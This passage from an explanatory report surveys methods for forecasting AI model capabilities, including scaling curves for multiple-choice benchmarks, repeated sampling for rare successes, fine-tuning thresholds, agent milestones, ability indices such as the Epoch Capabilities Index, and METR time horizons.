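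Multiple-choice tests pose a difficulty of their own. Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the earlier "mirage" paper, studied it with Schoelkopf and other colleagues in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They followed individual questions through each step of the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a score, and checked at every step how closely each question's result rose or fell with training compute. They used five model families and a dozen well-known benchmarks, with ARC-Challenge as the main illustration.

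1. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. For about 90% of questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with compute.
2. Converting the logarithm into a probability leaves the order of the models unchanged, so a rank correlation stays the same.
3. The next step divides this probability by the total probability of all the listed options. Now only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
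4. Accuracy then records only whether the correct option ranks first, which weakened the relation further.

Forecasts become less accurate at step 3 because it is the first step that depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it divides the other 0.6 equally among three wrong options, since each gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Its loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

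A model can even start getting a question wrong as its loss on the correct answer falls. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 2% and its closest rival 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model might raise these to 3% and 4%, because both are sensible replies. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it now chooses the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together with compute, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

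They argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is likely enough to compete with the correct answer, so shifts in opposite directions may not have opposite effects. Modeling this properly would require predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, which nobody has shown to be possible. The Brier score, which had removed some jumps in the 2023 paper, didn't help much here because it too depends on the wrong options, so it can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

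Bhagia and colleagues could forecast MMLU well from the correct answers alone because they fitted their second curve to real scores, which already included the typical effect of the wrong answers in small models. That is enough if the effect keeps changing in the same way as models grow. They also tried a task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It made the second step more accurate on average, but the complete MMLU forecasts were off by 9 and 10 points. The new loss varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it became large errors in predicted accuracy.

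The mechanism applies only to multiple-choice tests. When a model has to write a program or a proof, there is no fixed set of wrong answers to compare, and forecasting is more often hard because small models never succeed.

### Tests that don't follow a simple curve

The methods so far assume that scores follow a simple curve. Lourie and colleagues checked how often this is true by re-examining the 46 tests in a study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that average performance was predictable from loss. They sorted the tests into six groups by how the score changed as loss fell.

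| Shape | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but individual models scatter widely |
| Trendless | It has no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then rises steeply |

Only 18 of the 46 tests (39%) were predictable in this sense. Among the other 28, the breakthrough tests still fit an S-shaped curve, the kind Bhagia and colleagues use, but such a curve is hard to extrapolate before the rise. The shape also depended on the experiment. Ten of the tests appeared in a second study, where CommonsenseQA, which changed direction in the first study, followed a clean curve. The two studies differed in details such as the model design and the number of answer options. BoolQ,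 a test with yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Breakthroughs are the hardest curves to forecast because the scores before the rise don't determine the scores after it. Du and colleagues found jumps that remained under a different metric, and they connect such jumps to the pretraining loss. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise Du and colleagues' claim as saying that performance becomes predictable only once this loss has fallen below a certain threshold. Models of different sizes with the same loss tend to perform alike, so a threshold found with one size may apply to another.

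But finding the threshold first requires models with losses on both sides of it. If every existing model has a loss of 1.974 or more and fails the task, the threshold could be 1.95 or 1.90. The tenfold increase in compute in the Chinchilla example, which lowers the loss to 1.921, would be enough if the threshold were 1.95 but not if it were 1.90.

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that includes the break. Krajewski and colleagues used the version with one break:

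Q = a + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Apart from the constant a, this formula gives two nearly straight lines with different slopes on a plot with logarithmic axes. The break between them is at compute d, c₁ is the change in slope, and f determines how gradual the bend is. If c₁ = 1 and f = 0.25, the last factor is 0.1 at ten times d, which divides the second term by ten. At a tenth of d, the factor is 0.999975, which barely changes that term. No realistic set of test results could reveal a difference that small, so someone with data only from before the break can't estimate where it is or how large it will be.

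The formula works fairly well once the data include the break. In Krajewski and colleagues' extrapolations, its average error was 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for their simpler law, and it was more accurate than that law on six of the twelve tests.

### What distinguishes the successful forecasts

Extrapolation distance alone doesn't explain which forecasts succeed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested standard fits on Delphi, the Marin team's series of models. The largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOP, solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems, but models trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved only 0.5 to 2%. The table compares these fits with the earlier results.

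| Forecast | Increase in compute | Were the smaller models clearly above chance? | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues, four best tests, 13B | About 200 times | Yes | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Bhagia and colleagues, two ARC tests, 13B | About 200 times | Yes | 10 to 11 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, GSM8K | Up to 6.7 times | Yes | 5.6 |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard fit, GSM8K | 10 times | Mostly not | 12 |
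| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard fit, GSM8K | 1,000 times | No | 13 |

Using models with a hundred times more compute barely improved the Delphi forecast, because almost all of those models still scored near zero. The direction of such errors is unpredictable. Both Delphi fits predicted scores that were too low. But when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a curve to two small Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition, it predicted nearly 100% for the largest model, which scored 12%.

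Scores above chance aren't sufficient for an accurate forecast, as the ARC tests show. Bhagia and colleagues found that the more a small model's task loss fluctuated near the end of training, the larger the error of the second curve tended to be (a correlation of 0.82), so these fluctuations can serve as a warning. They left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main set of eight tests because the results were noisy. That is reasonable for a developer who wants a dependable measure of progress, but it makes the average error lower than it would be on unscreened tests.

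The ladder's forecasts also get worse if it uses too little compute. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the 7B model's, the prediction error on MMLU rose from about 1% of the score to about 12%. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds that scaling laws hold even at a few million parameters with careful tuning, but those laws are for pretraining loss.

Averaging scores across tests also makes forecasts more accurate, because errors on individual tests can offset one another. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) used the two-step method on 17 selected tests and converted their average into a forecast for the full suite of 22. It predicted a score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387. The errors on individual tests could have been much larger than this difference of 0.3 percentage points.

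These results don't conflict with Barak's claim, which was about tasks that current models can't yet do. The positive results mostly concern average scores on tests that small models can partly do. When all of a developer's own models score at chance, the developer can use outside models to estimate the curve relating loss to accuracy. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, a forecast for the largest Delphi model was made this way, using outside models that had already begun to solve the problems. This method can't be used for an ability that no existing model has.

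## Detecting an ability before ordinary tests show it

A model that fails 100 attempts at a task may still succeed once in 10,000. Knowing that rate is useful because, if ten times the compute divides the error on each component by √10, as in the earlier examples, the rate rises to about 5%. There are several methods for detecting signals this weak on the target task itself, and most don't require knowing its components.

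### Sampling until an answer passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which gives a model the same question repeatedly until it has answered correctly r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K, so two successes in 8,000 attempts give an estimate of 0.025%. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a question after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

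When sampling stops after a small fixed number of successes, r, the estimated success rate r/K, where K is the number of samples drawn, is too high on average. If the true rate is one in a thousand and sampling stops at the first success, the average estimate is about seven in a thousand, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. The formula (r − 1)/(K − 1), with r at least 2, removes this bias. Since the bias affects small and large models alike, it probably distorts the measured rates more than the comparison between forecast and result.

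Hu and colleagues then derived a curve for extrapolating the pass rate. They assumed that one string of tokens dominates the correct answers and treated each of its tokens as a component. They also assumed that a good enough model could bring the loss on each token to zero, and that all these losses fall as the same power of the model's size P. That gives

pass rate = exp(−c/Pᵃ)

This has the same form as Krajewski and colleagues' law, with model size in place of compute.

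To test this, they trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the curve to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the pass rate of the largest.

| Test | Training data | Measured | Forecast, one curve for the test | Forecast, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
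| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result, the forecast of 5.987%, was off by only 0.05% of the measured value. It was the most accurate of the four forecasts, and the Emoji Movie forecast made the same way was 19% too high. For the single-question curves, when sampling produced too few successes, Hu and colleagues estimated the pass rate from the model's loss on a reference answer, using easier questions to learn how the two were related. The largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest, a much smaller step than Barak's factor of ten.

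Some abilities did not follow the curve. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, performance improved faster and faster as models grew. Hu and colleagues couldn't classify the other three because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. They could fit the accelerating curves afterwards but did not predict them.

They also proved that a task's having several steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the curve, progress on the whole task slows relative to the curve, because the hardest step eventually limits the model. Acceleration is possible if a model has several routes to the answer and a route that improves quickly overtakes the one that worked best at first. Hu and colleagues call their test of this explanation superficial. If the explanation is right, though, rare successes in small models may come from a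 route that larger models no longer use, and a forecast based on those successes would be too low.

### The cost of seeing a rare success

If a model has a pass rate of p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

attempts. One success shows that the model can do the task but hardly measures how often. For a standard error of about 10% of the rate, the tester needs around 100 successes.

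| Pass rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Attempts for about 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

Each tenfold fall in the pass rate means that detecting the ability takes ten times as many attempts. That is practical for short programs that a computer can test in seconds. But if each attempt takes an AI agent an hour, 30,000 attempts take 3.4 years of running time, and a person who needs five minutes to judge each result would spend 2,500 hours on them.

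The checker must also accept wrong answers less often than the model gives right ones. If it accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, a model that never succeeds will seem to have a pass rate of one in 10,000. Hu and colleagues removed films with titles such as "It" from the Emoji Movie test because a model could produce such a common word by chance. For the same reason, PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a guess may be right a quarter of the time.

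A newer study by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, suggests that forecasts from repeated sampling can span more than a factor of 2.6. They tested Pythia models on 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems. They measured the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, for k up to 10,000, and used models trained with less compute to predict the result of the largest, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train.

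On GSM8K, with k = 1 or k = 100, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models with about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error was then around 10% of the logarithm of the success rate. For a true rate of 5%, that error would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. With k = 10,000, reliable forecasts required including models with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. When only smaller models were available, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

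Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting success from the probability a model assigns to a worked solution. The constants in this formula barely changed even when fitted to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, although the forecasts were no more accurate overall. A forecaster can't use this version for a problem nobody has solved. All these forecasts predict average success over a set of problems.

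Small models can also fail because their developers chose poor training settings. When *Small-Scale Experiments* tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, it found no visible scaling law for the loss. It needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one. Rare successes are probably at least as sensitive to these settings as the loss is, so a forecaster who tries too few may mistake a badly trained model for one that lacks the ability.

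### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning lets weaker models score above chance, and that with more examples, even weaker models can do so. They used this trend to predict when models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

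They described accuracy as flat down to some pretraining loss L₀ and rising in a straight line below it:

accuracy = B + A · max(L₀ − L, 0)

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the accuracy before the rise, and A is the slope. Ordinary testing can't locate L₀ when every available model is at chance, but after fine-tuning on D examples, some of those models are past the threshold. Repeating this with different amounts of data shows how the threshold moves, and Snell and colleagues fitted that movement with

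L₀(D) = k · (ln D)^α + m

where k, α and m are constants. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, they set D to the handful of worked examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

They tested the method on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences. They fitted the curves to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, taken while its accuracy was at or near chance, and used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to help find the true thresholds. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one in loss.

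They then removed the most advanced snapshots to see how early a forecast could succeed. In the earliest successful forecast for MMLU, the first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the fit. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The limit isn't sharp, since one GSM8K forecast failed even though another with less data had succeeded.

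Counting any error up to 0.1 as a success is generous over such short distances. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising compute from 10²² to 4.3 × 10²² FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.07. The comparison is rough because the models here learned from different data, but it suggests that a forecast could be wrong by the whole distance it was supposed to cover and still count as a success. Many of the forecasts that used all the snapshots had errors well below 0.1.

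Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a harder set of programming problems. Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of these on the first try. Using fine-tuned versions of the models, the researchers predicted that accuracy would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

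For a developer worried about a dangerous ability, a lead of four times the compute is useful but short, about ten months at the estimated fivefold annual growth in compute for the largest models. The method needs access to the model's weights and solved examples, often at least a few hundred. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might bring out an ability the model already has or speed up the learning of a new one. They think it may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

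### Separating easy questions from hard ones

An average can stay flat because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and other multiple-choice tests and sorted the questions by how well the weaker models did on them. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the probability the model gives to all the listed options.

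As compute increased, scores on the easy questions rose, fell, then rose again, while scores on the hard questions fell before they rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the average stayed flat until both groups were improving.

One easy question is which of four products comes from cacao seeds. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters gave chocolate a probability of 37%, one with 160 million gave it 71%, and one with a billion gave it only 32%. A hard question is in which direction heat does not flow. Small models tended to respond as if the "not" were missing, giving an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without it and 18% to the correct one.

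Wu and Lo's method, Slice-and-Sandwich, splits the questions into three groups by difficulty and drops the middle one. It fits separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models from before average performance starts to climb, then extrapolates both curves and averages them. A further fit converts this average into accuracy. Using only models below about 3 × 10²² FLOP, the method predicted the later rise on MMLU, while an ordinary S-shaped curve did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but did not predict the acceleration.

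These were not real forecasts, however, because Wu and Lo used the larger models' results to choose the point where the climb begins. They also chose the curves to fit the shapes they had already seen, a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions. More flexible curves extrapolated badly, and so did the original choice on MMLU when they cut off the data somewhat earlier. Someone who didn't know that a rise was coming would have had little reason to pick the settings that worked.

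Sorting the questions by difficulty may also create part of the pattern. "Easy" here means only that weak models scored well, and the easiest group includes a question about how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. If weak models share a bias, such as favouring certain answers, they will score well on questions where the bias happens to help. Larger models without the bias would then seem to get worse at easy questions and better at hard ones. Wu and Lo did not find the opposing trends on three tests where average performance rose steadily.

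### Milestones for agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task, which makes thousands of full attempts very expensive. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such a task into milestones. Testers start the agent with the earlier milestones already complete, measure how often it reaches the next one, and multiply the rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, its estimated pass rate for the whole task is one in 10,000. With 100 runs per milestone, 400 partial runs would usually give an estimate within a factor of two, while seeing one success on the whole task would probably take thousands of full runs.

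This saving depends on a list of steps that somebody wrote down, so milestones are an assumed decomposition.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks that OpenAI's models could sometimes complete, so that the estimates could be compared with real pass rates. It used tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should have favoured milestones. When a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, nine of the ten real rates fell within the estimates' 97.5% intervals. When only the final answer had to be right, three did, and the method consistently underestimated the agents' pass rates.

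Agents can reach a right answer without passing the listed milestones, or pass them in a different order, as people do when filling in a crossword. Højmark and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem for complex work such as debugging a large program, which may have several good starting points. Underestimating a dangerous ability is more worrying than overestimating it.

They also tested a method for agents that can't get past a milestone. An expert looks through several of the model's possible next actions, most probable first, and picks the first that would help. The method multiplies the estimated pass rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is that action's position on the list. Even if the most probable action always helps, each step halves the estimate, so ten easy steps reduce it to less than one in a thousand. The estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the real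 rates.

Even when an agent fails every run at every milestone, testers can set an upper limit on its chance of completing the task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that this limit depends heavily on what happens after a failure. They reanalysed a task from Phuong and colleagues' tests in which the agent had failed ten times at each of four milestones.

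Suppose a developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within a given number of tries, where a try is one attempt at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failed runs support that claim for up to 185 tries. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same runs support it for only 10 tries, because the agent then needs four successes in total rather than four in a row.

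Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that it would do no better in real use than from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test results can't confirm the last assumption. The amount of computation an agent may use matters too, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

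All these figures describe the current agent. To forecast how a more capable agent would perform, testers would need to extrapolate a curve for each milestone, and they can't fit a curve to ten failures at a milestone.

### Tasks with nothing to measure

The VP versus VNP problem shows how little evidence these methods may provide. A computer can check a formal proof, so testers could have sampled as many attempts from earlier models as their budget allowed, but sampling finds nothing if a model lacks a necessary technique. Fine-tuning would have required solved examples of the same task, and there were none. Training on other theorems might have helped, but only if the forecaster assumed that those theorems needed similar techniques. Nobody could have written reliable milestones for the proof either.

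Nobody can safely carry out thousands of plans for biological weapons to see which ones work, so testers have to rely on experts' scores. If the experts misjudge even a small share of the plans, their mistakes could easily outnumber a weak model's rare successes.

These methods also require somebody to choose a task to test, so they can't reveal an ability that no one has thought to look for, even if the current model already shows it once in a hundred attempts.

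## Forecasting a task from results on other tasks

Even when every attempt at a target task fails, a model's results on other tasks may help predict its performance on that task. Similarly, a teacher can predict that a student who does well in algebra and physics will probably do well in an engineering exam, without listing the steps in any of the questions.

To make such predictions for AI, researchers give each model a latent ability score S, which they infer from its results on many tests. They give each task a difficulty score D on the same scale, and predict success from the gap between the two:

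success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(S − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope a determines how quickly success rises as ability passes difficulty. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 has an ability score of 150, which is 4.6 above the benchmarks' difficulty. That difference multiplied by WeirdML's slope is 0.37, so the formula predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−0.37)), or 59%, on WeirdML. The same calculation predicts 72% on ARC-AGI. For a model with an ability score of 164, the formula predicts 82% on WeirdML and 98% on ARC-AGI.

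This calculation replaces the number of components with the difficulty and the slope, both of which come from the results of models that have already attempted the task.

### From compute to ability scores

A forecast from training compute also needs a link between compute and ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for one in existing models. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

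They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. These sums, called principal components, are unrelated to the components of a task. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects HumanEval, the programming test.

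Their forecast has two steps. For models in one family, each ability score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ · ln C + ν

The success rate q on a harder task then depends on the ability scores:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The constants θ and ν differ between families, while the βs and α are the same for all of them. Ruan and colleagues are assuming that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Ten times as much compute raises the first score by about 0.53 for Meta's Llama 2 models but by only 0.14 for its older OPT models. Within each of the twelve families they plotted, the straight line accounted for at least 94% of the variation in the first score. However, some families had only a few models, and a good fit to a line is not very surprising with three points.

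"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" pools model families from different developers, which gives it many more models to fit than any one developer had trained. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, it predicts GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and reports that the prediction was precise. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. The paper also uses models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict some abilities that others had called emergent. It finds that results from 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough for many such forecasts.

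Ruan and colleagues predicted how GPT-4, an existing model, would do on new tasks. They had to place it on their scale by its scores on the simpler benchmarks because its training compute is undisclosed. Such predictions are useful because agent tests are expensive, but the result doesn't show that performance can be forecast before training. Someone forecasting before the training run would also have to predict the ability scores from compute, and the θ for a new family is unknown until somebody has trained a few of its models.

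### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known ability score today is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which assigns each model a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, partly because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. If some models have been evaluated on both an old test and a new one, their results connect the two, so models from 2023 and 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if no single test suits both.

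Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, by finding which values would make the observed scores likely, and gets a range for each value. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not training compute, release date or developer. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information about its ability. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

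Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on 11 November 2026, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A separate Epoch AI analysis from September estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

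A high score on the index doesn't guarantee success at a particular kind of work. Hong gave six models, including those two, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model's results can also vary widely within one subject. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of about 142 scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. The index accounts for this gap by giving FrontierMath a higher difficulty, which is possible only because some models have solved part of it.

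Results barely constrain the difficulty of a task that no model can do. Suppose a model with an index of 174 succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If the task has ARC-AGI's slope, its difficulty is about 207, and the best model, improving by 14 points a year, would reach a 50% success rate in a little over two years. If the task has WeirdML's slope, its difficulty is about 260, and reaching 50% would take six years. If the model never succeeded, these figures would be only lower limits.

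### Rating what a question demands

A forecaster could avoid this problem by judging a task's difficulty from its content. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed 18 rubrics for doing so in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The rubrics, called the ADeLe scales (for "annotated demand levels"), each rate one kind of demand from 0 upwards. Some cover reasoning, attention or a model's awareness of its own knowledge, others cover knowledge of a subject such as the natural sciences, and a few cover features such as how unusual the question is.

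Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate questions from 63 tasks. It read each question with each rubric and assigned a level, so one question might need a lot of logical reasoning and little chemistry. The researchers also collected the answers of 15 language models and used the results to build an ability profile for each model. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

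For each of the 15 models, they then trained a simple predictor that uses a question's 18 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering it correctly. Forecasting a single question is closer to Barak's problem than forecasting a benchmark average. This predictor was more accurate than those that worked from the question's text, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training. A forecaster can rate a new question before any model has attempted it, which the ECI doesn't allow.

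These ratings are the nearest thing available to a decomposition, but they don't include the number of steps, the techniques needed or a rule for combining steps. Two proofs can both need level-5 reasoning even if one has five difficult steps and the other has fifty, or if the second needs a technique that the first doesn't. The predictor instead learns an average relation between ratings and success from questions whose answers people already know.

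The rater also has to understand what a question requires, which is a reasonable assumption for a chemistry exam. Before November 2026, a rater could have given an open problem such as VP versus VNP the highest level for mathematical reasoning, but it could have given the same level to many other open problems, some of which AI has solved and some of which it hasn't. Each predictor is also specific to an existing model, so to forecast the next model's results, someone would first have to extrapolate its ability on all 18 scales.

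### Time horizons

Human working time is another substitute for difficulty, and people can estimate it for almost any task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled contractors to do most of them, gives an AI agent six independent attempts at each, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate. This curve is the formula from the start of the section, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

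GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why success falls with length, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, as measured in human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

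success rate = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its 50% horizon. Ord found that this described METR's early data fairly well. It is the pᵏ formula again, with each minute of human work as one component. For GPT-5, the chance of failure would be about 0.5% per minute, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99% |
| 21 minutes | 90% |
| 44 minutes | 80% |
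| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% |
| 8 hours | 9% |

In this model, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. To complete a 40-hour task 80% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 124 hours, which is 5.8 doublings above GPT-5's.

Ord's formula uses only an estimate of the task's length and one measured number for the agent, its horizon, so a forecaster doesn't have to list the task's steps. But it seems to describe averages over many tasks rather than any single task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length carried the same risk per minute, we would expect GPT-5 to succeed in six out of six attempts on less than 7% of the tasks, and to fail all six on less than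 5%. So something other than length affected which of these tasks GPT-5 could do. A forecaster who knew its horizon exactly would know roughly how many two-hour tasks it could do, but would have little idea which ones.

Even on average, how long a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

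Long tasks may also be difficult in a different way from short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people can rarely divide an hour of debugging between several workers, because each action depends on everything before it. A project that takes a month is easier to divide, and one that takes years almost has to be divided. Many long projects may therefore be collections of shorter tasks, in which case an agent that is reliable at 80-hour tasks might be able to manage much larger ones. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A mathematician's year of work on one hard conjecture may not be a collection of shorter tasks. For Barak's problem, this means that people can list the parts of some of the longest tasks but may be unable to list those of a much shorter one.

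### How fast horizons grow

METR plots horizons against release dates, so the trend combines the effects of compute with those of everything else developers change. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that horizons on METR's tasks had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. The 5.8 doublings to 124 hours would take about 26 months at the fastest rate and 40 months at the slowest.

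Even the fastest growth rate soon looked too slow. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

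In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

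The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human had completed, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at the 2025 rate.

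### The dispute over internal data

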